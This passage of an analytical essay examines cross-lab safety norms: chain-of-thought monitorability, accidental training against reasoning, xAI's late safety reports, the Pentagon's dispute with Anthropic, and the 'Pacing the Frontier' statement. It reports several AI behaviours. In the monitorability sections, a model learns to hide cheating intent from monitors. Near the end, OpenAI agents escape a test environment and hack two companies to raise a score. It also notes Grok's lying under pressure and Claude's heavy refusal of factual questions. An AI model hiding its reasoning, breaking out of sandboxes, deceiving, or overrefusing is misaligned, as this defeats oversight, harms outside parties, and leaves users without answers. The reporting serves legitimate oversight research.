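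People also moved between these groups. Tomek Korbak, one of the two lead authors, worked at the UK AI Security Institute when the paper came out in July. By November, FAR.AI listed him at OpenAI, and he was still arguing for the paper's standard. A count of authors by employer therefore describes only the month of publication, since outside authors may join AI companies within months.

### Would the labs keep to it?

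Readers debated this as soon as the paper was announced on LessWrong, in a post also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. One commenter was pleased but noted that the paper "doesn't commit anyone to anything". It only created common knowledge of the danger, meaning that everyone knew about it and knew that the others did too. That may still be useful, because an engineer who objects to grading the reasoning can now point to a document that the head of research signed.

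Another commenter doubted that any rule against training on the reasoning would last. The commenter recalled that a few years earlier, safety researchers had favoured rewarding models for good reasoning steps, because rewarding only the results might teach models to reach them in ways nobody could follow. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had all published work along these lines, but rewarding results turned out to work much better, so the labs did that. The commenter concluded that companies will break a safety rule if it holds back capability and breaking it does no obvious immediate harm, and praised the authors for asking companies to weigh the downsides instead of proposing a rigid rule.

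Shah did not think there had been much of a line to cross. He remembered perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands, who had favoured rewarding the reasoning for safety reasons. Another participant agreed, and thought the new paper had already won wider agreement than the old idea ever did. If they are right, the history is a weaker warning than it first seems. Either way, the incentive the first commenter described is real. A company that finds plans to deceive users in its model's reasoning could fairly easily remove the embarrassing text by penalising it, and the model might even behave better for a while.

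### What the labs did next

OpenAI took up the first recommendation in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which introduced a set of tests and used them to study how monitorability changes as models get more training and more time to think. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and code for the main measure, g-mean², in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. This measure is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent behaviour that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and leaves 80% of innocent behaviour unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. The release lets other companies and outside researchers measure monitorability in the same way.

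The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members are the large AI developers, also endorsed the paper's main request within six months. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published in January, cited Korbak and his co-authors and recommended that companies treat monitorability as a key metric when they develop and deploy models.

OpenAI and Anthropic then both broke the best-known part of the norm, apparently by accident. During some of OpenAI's training, the graders that scored its models' work could see the chains of thought. OpenAI published an analysis of the effects, which included evidence that the error had not made the models harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit with two authors on the 2025 paper, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

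Redwood Research was harsher about Anthropic. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it reported that the company had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second separate incident of this kind at Anthropic. Redwood worried less about this model than about a company making similar mistakes with a more powerful system, when AI does most of the work and people have less time to check it.

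An earlier experiment shows why such accidents could matter. Bowen Baker, one of the joint paper's senior authors, and his colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Korbak and his co-authors cited this study when discussing the risks of grading the reasoning directly.

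Outsiders would have had little chance of learning about the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies had kept quiet. Both companies reported the accidents and called them errors, which is decent evidence that they accept the norm. Redwood also criticized Anthropic, which shows that an outside group would apply the norm to a company whose staff had helped write it.

### Norms that cost little to keep

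AI companies have their own reasons not to grade the reasoning. Their engineers read it to learn why a model failed a task or how it cheated on a test, and the companies use it to monitor agents working on their own systems. Grading would make the text look nicer but less useful for these purposes. A company could therefore respect this part of the norm without caring what outsiders thought of it.

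Other parts could be much more expensive to follow. A company might have to delay a product because its reasoning had become harder to monitor, or pass up a more capable architecture because it reasons without words. These are the cases where the community's standard would clearly conflict with the employer's interest.

OpenAI came close to such a case with GPT-6 Astra. Its system card, quoted at length in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reported that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models. When Astra misbehaved, its reasoning was less likely to contain evidence of it. OpenAI published this result, as the 2025 paper had asked, and released the model. The release did not violate the paper, which asked companies only to weigh monitorability alongside other factors, and OpenAI may have done so carefully. But because OpenAI could have met that standard by either releasing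 the model or holding it back, we learn little about what the company would sacrifice for monitorability. The post's author expected monitoring to keep getting harder and saw no promising backup.

The conflict may well intensify. When OpenAI introduced its tests, it wrote that researchers there and elsewhere in the industry worried that monitorability might be fragile to changes in training methods and data, and even to continued scaling. A company can stop grading chains of thought without making its models worse, but it can't easily stop scaling them up while its rivals continue.

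The UK AI Security Institute has already seen monitorability weaken in the models it tests before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), notes that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote the technical report, also signed the 2025 paper.

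So the norm against grading the reasoning has mostly held, apart from accidents, but models have still become harder to monitor. This doesn't necessarily mean the community lacked influence, because if the main cause is the scaling-up of models, this could have happened even if the labs had conscientiously followed every recommendation. It does mean that following the norm is weak evidence that the labs would make a real sacrifice. Better evidence would be a lab turning down a clear gain in capability to keep its model's reasoning readable, and no lab is publicly known to have done that.

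Some researchers now think that avoiding training on the reasoning is not enough to keep it monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning may leave out the relevant information, state it unintelligibly, or state it clearly to a monitor that still draws the wrong conclusion. The paper treats the first as especially serious, because no improvement to the monitor can recover missing information. It found that training a model explicitly to be monitorable helped, though it is not yet known whether the gains would survive further training or a model that tried to evade the monitor. If such training works, a ban on all training on the reasoning would exclude one of the better remedies. The 2025 statement left room for this kind of training, which now looks wise as well as diplomatic.

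Others want the labs to disclose more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), from November, treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, with an indicator for each. If several indicators worsen at once, outsiders can look for the earliest broken link to see where monitoring first failed, which they could not do with a single overall score. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) shows that badly specified rewards can also make models harder to monitor. Researchers outside the labs are still refining the standard, but they depend on the labs for most of the measurements.

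### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

On 27 August 2025, six weeks after the joint paper, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Each company used its own tests and relaxed some of the usual safeguards on its own models so that the other could see their underlying behavior. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions it was unsure of, up to 70% of them in one test.

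The companies took more of a risk here than with the joint paper, because a rival chose the tests and published the results, some of which were unflattering. Of Kelley's two functions, the exercise mainly served the comparative one, since it let researchers at each company see how their own models measured up. It could also have become normative if companies had come to expect such tests and to think badly of a lab that refused.

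But OpenAI and Anthropic each needed the other's permission to test its models. In late July Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, although it said that access for safety testing would continue. The models were also already on the market, so neither company had to delay a release because of the other's findings. It would have been much harder for them to agree to tests before release that gave each company the power to delay the other's model.

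### What co-authorship data can show

One well-chosen paper might mislead readers about how often people from different institutions work together. Two large studies of co-authorship give a broader picture, although neither sorts researchers by the lab that employs them.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a paper at the 2026 IASEAI conference, Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They measured homophily, here the share of co-authorship ties that join two people in the same field. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

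The overall figure is higher than the other two because a tie between the fields is included in each field's figure but counted only once in the total. Based on the percentages, for every 100 ties between two safety researchers there are about 36 between the fields and 77 between two ethics researchers. Safety's homophily is then 100 out of 136, and the overall figure is 177 out of 213.

A few people connect the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, overall homophily rose to 90.7%. This supports the complaint about insularity and suggests that a lab employee who looks to fellow safety researchers for standards will hear relatively little from people who study bias or discrimination. But the study does not distinguish a paper by two Anthropic colleagues from a paper by one person at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. It also leaves out preprints that never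 appeared at a conference, although much of this community publishes that way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and signed the 2025 paper, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too slow.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examines collaboration between universities and companies in about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. Its index divides the share of papers with authors from both sectors by the share expected if authors teamed up at random. The monthly values were mostly between 0.23 and 0.37, compared with 1 for random mixing.

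A worked example shows where such low numbers come from. Their data imply that about 72% of authors were academics and 28% worked in industry. If five authors came together at random, the probability that both sectors would be represented is

$$1-(0.72)^5-(0.28)^5\approx 0.80$$

Only 15% to 25% of papers had authors from both. Taking 20% as typical gives an index of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

The researchers could not classify the authors' employers for a large minority of papers, including 37% of those from 2025. When they estimated the missing affiliations from hand-checked samples, the index rose to between 0.33 and 0.47, still far below 1. They suspect that the cost of computing power keeps academics out of the most advanced work, which may be part of the explanation. But random mixing is a very demanding baseline. People mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution, so researchers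 at any two universities would probably score well below 1 too.

This index also cannot show how often safety teams at rival labs write papers together, because it counts a paper by people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as pure industry, just like a paper by two people at the same company.

Someone could answer the question by labelling each author with their employer at the time of each paper, but very long author lists could distort the result. The 2025 paper has 820 pairs of authors, of which 173 join people from different labs among Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In a network linking every pair of co-authors, it would look like a burst of collaboration, even though many of those pairs may have done no more together than comment on a shared draft. Counting papers instead would give the 2025 paper the same weight as a year-long experiment by two people.

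### Who has to approve a paper

Transformer reports that around 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what staff could publish and post online as they turned their research into products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and signed the Right to Warn letter, said he had been relatively insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that this would be harder now.

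A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity because he feared retaliation, described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and few were about whether it was right. He also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

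He is one anonymous source at one company, and OpenAI has since published some plainly unflattering things, including the fall in Astra's monitorability. But even a moderately strict review would affect joint papers more than others, because every employer involved can object. Suppose that each of three labs would approve 80% of papers on some sensitive subject, and that they decide independently. All three would approve only about half of them:

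$$0.8^3\approx 0.51$$

Authors would probably soften the wording of the other half before submitting it, rather than wait for a refusal. This could explain why the 2025 paper asks developers to "consider" monitorability and names no company that had done badly. The authors' own explanation is also credible, since they were unsure whether some kinds of training on the reasoning might do more good than harm. The published text alone doesn't show how much of the caution was scientific.

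The former employee thought the review also influenced which projects people were willing to start. Researchers who expected the company to block a paper saw little point in spending months on it. Nobody can count the papers that were never written for this reason. A joint project would be even easier to abandon, because one hesitant employer can put off everyone else.

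## Researchers speaking about another company: xAI in 2025 and the Pentagon dispute in 2026

In July 2025, the month of the joint paper on monitoring, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on X. Anyone can post such criticism, while a joint paper may need approval from several employers. In February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. Many of them wanted their own employers to refuse the Pentagon, a powerful customer, whereas the critics of xAI had asked nothing of theirs.

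### The missing report on Grok 4

xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the usual safety report. Days earlier, its chatbot had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, but said "it's not about competition". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that he criticized xAI for publishing nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities and said it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training. He named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as labs that did publish such reports. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's release "reckless" and a break with the practice of other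 major labs.

The practice Barak and Marks defended came partly from governments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, traces it to a White House meeting in July 2023, where several companies promised to publish reports on their most powerful new models. xAI did not join them, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it promised to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. Barak and Marks were therefore asking xAI to do roughly what it had already promised.

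The critics' own side had not always followed this practice. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* noted that OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1 and that Google had published one of its reports months late. Marks conceded that both companies "have issues", but said they at least tested their models before release and recorded the results.

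Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI who had complained about Anthropic's influence on outside researchers, replied that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, so outsiders could not check this. His reply also did not address the main complaint, which was that xAI had published nothing.

### What xAI published afterwards

About five weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, reported results for misuse, honesty and dangerous knowledge. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI considered the overall risk low because of its safeguards, which included filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons.

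These results make the delay look worse. Marks had wondered whether xAI's tests would show that Grok 4 needed more safeguards, and on biology they evidently did. Yet *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post from the AI Lab Watch blog, said the model had no meaningful guardrails when it was released in July. The post also reported that about a week after xAI published the card, Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions on making a nerve agent, though it later began to refuse some such requests.

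xAI also published a risk management framework in August. Its main test for loss of control was MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. The framework allowed xAI to deploy a model if it lied in less than half of the cases. Grok 4 scored 43%. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that this was not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework contained no such exception. The AI Lab Watch author thought MASK said almost nothing about catastrophic risk anyway, so that passing it would not have been reassuring either.

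xAI has continued to publish these reports. They include xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) from September, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) from November and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from April. It is hard to say how much of this is due to Barak, Marks and the other critics. A draft of the risk framework from early 2025 had promised an update within three months, so xAI was already late when they spoke up. The law later gave it another reason. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, states that it complies with California's SB 53, which took effect the next month.

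The criticism probably made xAI act somewhat sooner, but it seems to have affected the company's safety documents more than its safety work. One reason may be that xAI, according to AI Lab Watch, had very few safety staff. Peer disapproval influences people who care what those peers think, and xAI had few such employees to argue for a better framework.

### Why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

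US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* reports that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, because it did not believe Claude was safe for either purpose.

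On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth applied the label, which no American company had received before, and forbade military contractors to do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

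The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI over classified work, and xAI had agreed to terms earlier that week.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "continue to refuse" the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. It described the Pentagon as playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece 2026). A public list of signatures could meet Hyman's condition that people know a group's norm, since an OpenAI engineer would otherwise have had little idea what Google's engineers thought.

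Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on the open letter on 27 February. The blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI by the next day, for a total of 666. Google, a far larger company, employed 86% of these signatories. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reported nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported almost a thousand.

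When the letter had some 450 signatures, about half of the signatories had given their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The rest signed anonymously, but the organisers had verified that they were current employees. The organisers worked for neither Google nor OpenAI, and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group.

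Any employee of the two companies could sign, and no published count shows how many signatories did safety research, though it was probably a small minority. Google staff also had their own tradition of objecting to military work. In 2018 nearly 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google And OpenAI Employees Back Anthropic In Pentagon Blacklist Legal Battle* (2026). The protest contributed to Google's decision not to renew the contract, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. The standard in the 2026 letter came from outside the signatories' employers, but the AI safety community was only one of its sources. Many signatories may have cared more about civil liberties or the ethics of war than about losing control of AI.

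### A brief on behalf of a profession

Anthropic sued the government on 9 March. Within hours, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI asked to file an amicus brief, which gives a court the views of people who are not parties to the case. They signed by name and in their personal capacities. The nonprofit Protect Democracy represented them.

*Google & OpenAI employees*, a post in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, reproduces the list of signatories, with 19 people from OpenAI and 18 from Google, including 14 at Google DeepMind. None of their job titles mentions safety or alignment, though a title such as "Member of Technical Staff" gives little indication of a person's work. At least a few are established alignment researchers, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, who also mentors MATS fellows. Others include software engineers, a product director and two people in sales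 and marketing. The best-known signatory is Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

The brief's signatories nevertheless claimed to represent more than 37 people. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes them as writing that Anthropic's concerns were "legitimate and widely recognized within our scientific community". WIRED's *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports that they also argued that blacklisting the company would chill professional debate about advanced AI. If the government can ruin a company for saying its product is unsafe for some purpose, researchers elsewhere may hesitate to say the same about their own companies' products.

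Doctors and lawyers often make this kind of argument, but they have professional bodies that can adopt a position and discipline members who violate it. AI researchers have no such body, so the signatories could only assert what their community believed. The letter's hundreds of signatures give the claim some support, although there was no equivalent letter for people who disagreed.

The signatories' expertise also covers only part of what they said. They are qualified to judge that current AI systems cannot reliably select human targets. But whether the government should have AI for mass surveillance is mainly a question about rights and power, on which engineers have no special authority. Their argument about debate is more convincing, because they know from experience what makes researchers keep quiet. However, employers restrict that debate too, as the former OpenAI employee's account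 of publication review suggests, and the court case concerned only the government.

The brief also said that the two limits must exist but could be established in various ways. An OpenAI employee could therefore sign it without saying that OpenAI should have insisted on Anthropic's contract terms.

Judge Rita Lin accepted the brief and four others on 12 March in a one-page order that did not discuss their contents. Two weeks later, she temporarily blocked the government's measures. In June, Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in court again, this time focusing on the risks of autonomous weapons (Briseño (2026), in *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*). Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, finding among other things that the government had violated the First Amendment, and called the government's record "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California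 (2026), in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). In September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way in a parallel case, finding that Hegseth had acted reasonably. The employees' effect on these rulings is impossible to isolate because retired military officers, civil liberties groups and others also filed briefs.

### What OpenAI and Google did

On 27 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. An OpenAI employee who signed the letter that day was therefore asking for something Altman had apparently just promised.

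Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Nolan reported that OpenAI seemed to accept terms Anthropic had rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and accused Altman of "straight up lies". Altman, apparently referring to Anthropic, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. OpenAI's staff then had to decide whether their company had kept its red lines, and the two chief executives disagreed about that.

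The letter had already described the problem, which was that each company had reason to fear that a rival would take the contract if it refused. Knowing what other employees think can give staff the confidence to object, but executives sign the contracts. To change the decision, employees would have had to make the deal more damaging to OpenAI, for example by leaving in large numbers.

At least one employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, quit because of the agreement. She had run OpenAI's hardware and robotics work for over a year, and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She was not a safety researcher, and it is unclear whether she had signed the letter. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, a weak source, reports that two OpenAI researchers, one of whom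 worked on alignment, publicly criticised the deal while still employed there. If that is right, they openly criticised their current employer, which no named OpenAI employee had done in the Right to Warn letter.

More than 100 AI employees at Google wrote separately to Dean, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, and asked for the same two limits on Google's Gemini models (The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*). Google kept negotiating, and in late April staff went further, asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, in a letter to refuse all classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had signed. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* counted more than 560 signatories, including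 over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, and said that Google was reportedly close to a deal.

The April letter argued that surveillance or autonomous killing could happen on classified work without employees' knowledge. Staff can hold a company to a limit only if they can find out when the company crosses it, so a promise to respect the two red lines gave them less assurance than a refusal to do classified work at all.

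There is no public sign that either company punished anyone for signing, though a missed promotion or an unwelcome transfer would rarely reach the press. Employees went back to court in June, which suggests they did not expect serious trouble, and Dean's signature on the first brief must have made signing safer for others at Google.

### Judging a rival and judging an employer

Researchers differed across these cases in what they asked of their own employers, so some of their actions may not count as standing up for shared standards.

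| Action | Asked of the employer | Employer's likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about xAI, July 2025 | Nothing | Served by criticism of a rival |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse some of the Pentagon's demands | Mixed: it could lose a customer, but gain a united front |
| Court brief, March 2026 | Nothing | Mostly served |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | Refuse all classified military work | Against |

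Barak and Marks could criticise xAI at little risk to their jobs. A researcher who cared only about OpenAI's market share might have written much the same posts as Barak, so they are weak evidence that either man would hold his own employer to the same standard. Barak's hesitation shows that he knew readers might suspect a competitive motive. Marks's admission about Google and OpenAI strengthens the evidence a little, because someone who only wanted to defend the established labs would have had no reason to make it.

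The court brief looks braver because employees were helping a competitor against their own government, but the government's action also threatened every AI company that might one day refuse a federal customer. Microsoft (Microsoft (2026)) and trade associations including TechNet filed their own briefs for Anthropic. Anthropic's court filings also list Google as an affiliate. OpenAI had more to gain than Google from Anthropic's exclusion, so its 19 signatories probably took the greater risk with their employer, though they were also defending the industry's freedom to set terms.

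People were also more willing to give their names when they asked nothing of their employer. All 37 signatories to the brief gave their names, while about half of the letter's early signatories stayed anonymous. The comparison is rough, because a court brief carries little weight without names and only confident people would have volunteered to sign it. Some of the letter's signatories may also have stayed anonymous because they feared the government. In July 2026, just under a quarter of the signatories to another statement by lab employees were anonymous (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*).

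People who criticize a current or former employer can have a lot more at stake than those who criticize another company. Todor Markov, one of the former OpenAI employees who asked to file a brief against the company's restructuring in 2025, told Fortune that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares, which would lose value if his side won. Protections for current employees were hard to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that the company did so only after the press exposed its non-disparagement terms.

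The February letter therefore comes closer to passing the test of conflict than the posts about xAI or the court brief, especially for anyone at OpenAI who signed after the company made its deal. The letter had 93 signatures from OpenAI on 28 February, up from nearly 50 in an early count, so some people may have signed after the deal. Unlike the staff who threatened to quit in 2023 to bring Altman back, the OpenAI signers were asking him to turn down business, and he did not.

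## The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement about the speed of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive also signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours. About three quarters of the signatories worked for companies that agreed with the statement, whereas the Google staff who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April had wanted their company to turn down business. Most of the July signatures are therefore weak evidence on the test of conflict.

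### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, is three paragraphs long. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems might then improve too fast for people to understand or control. Society therefore "may need the option to buy time". But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow down the whole field. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

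The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though some news coverage missed this, including ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). They also left open what would trigger a slowdown and who would enforce it.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

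The idea of slowing down was much older than the statement. The article *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reports that in 2023 Elon Musk and some 30,000 others asked every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and that none did. By the summer of 2026 some lab leaders had adopted a milder version. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and in mid-July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led international body that could slow the industry down if necessary. On the test of origin, people outside the labs argued for the general idea first, but the employees made their request only after two of the labs' leaders had said similar things.

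### Who organised and worded it

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, provided organisational support, according to *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026). Coverage of the statement included little about who funds them, so the best evidence of their independence is their other work. Encode campaigns for AI laws and claims some credit for an Illinois law that requires outside audits of frontier AI companies. In September, Encode and FAR.AI, which runs the alignment workshops, both signed a letter to Senate leaders declaring that AI labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026). Neither group would likely have signed if it depended heavily on the labs' goodwill. Guidelight's independence is harder to assess, though.

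The day after publication, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI development. It is unclear what OpenAI changed and whether the changes weakened the request or only made it clearer.

The signatories also seem to have had the White House in mind. They described their request as building on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz read this as an attempt to win over the administration by tying the request to its existing policy.

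### Counting the signatures

akrolsmir, a GitHub user, saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. It had 1,134 signatures, of which 267 were anonymous. Signatories had to verify their employment with a company email address or other proof, such as a photo of their badge, and this applied to the anonymous ones as well.

| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Of these, anonymous | Company's position that day |
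|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) | Endorsed; chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) | Endorsed; helped with the wording |
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) | No official endorsement |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) | Chief executive argued the opposite |
| Others | 18 | 3 (17%) | Varied |

The total had risen to 1,386 by November. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was the only conspicuous absence. A year earlier, xAI's missing safety report had provoked researchers at rival companies.

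Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated that by the evening of 28 July the statement had been signed by 9.8% of people at Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% at Google (199 of 10,219).

These rates are very rough because Trask took each company's size from LinkedIn, where former employees and contractors may list the company and some current employees have no profile. Huxiu guessed that about one in four Anthropic employees had signed, which would mean the company had only about 2,100 staff. Trask's count of 10,219 for Google must be for Google DeepMind, because Google as a whole is far larger. But the signatories also came from other parts of Google, including its cloud business, so the true rate for Google DeepMind is lower than 1.9% if his count is right.

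Even accurate rates would reveal little about safety researchers, who are a small minority at each company. The Anthropic signatories include recruiters and salespeople. Suppose that 400 of Trask's 5,567 people worked on safety. His 546 signatures could have come from 360 safety staff (90% of them) and 186 others (under 4%), or from 100 safety staff (25%) and 446 others (about 9%). Safety researchers would be far more likely than their colleagues to have signed in both cases, but in the second most of them would not have signed.

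The names are more informative than the signing rates. Jan Leike, Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah, Evan Hubinger, Sam Bowman, Drake Thomas, Boaz Barak and Samuel Marks signed. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the Right to Warn letter after leaving OpenAI, are listed as Anthropic employees. Joshua Achiam, who had objected to part of that letter, signed from OpenAI. So people who had disagreed about how far employees should go in public both signed this statement. However, nobody has counted the safety researchers who did not sign.

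Not signing is also poor evidence of disagreement. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), one supporter regretted missing the petition, which circulated while he was on vacation.

### Broad agreement, or agreement on a vague word

Mowshowitz called the statement the most important open letter in years. He thought the number and seniority of the signatories showed much wider support for preparing a slowdown than people had realised. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, found it striking that employees of companies with so many bitter rivalries had agreed on anything (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

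Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was glad the statement existed but thought it played down the danger. Its first sentence says a better future with AI "is not guaranteed", while by his account experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. He thought the phrase "address emerging risks" was ambiguous because readers would think of models that break out of test environments, while many signatories would be thinking of machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help much once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

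Mowshowitz also preferred Soares's sentence, but he defended the published one because he thought many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. The two therefore mostly agree about the danger but disagree about how much clarity to give up for more signatures.

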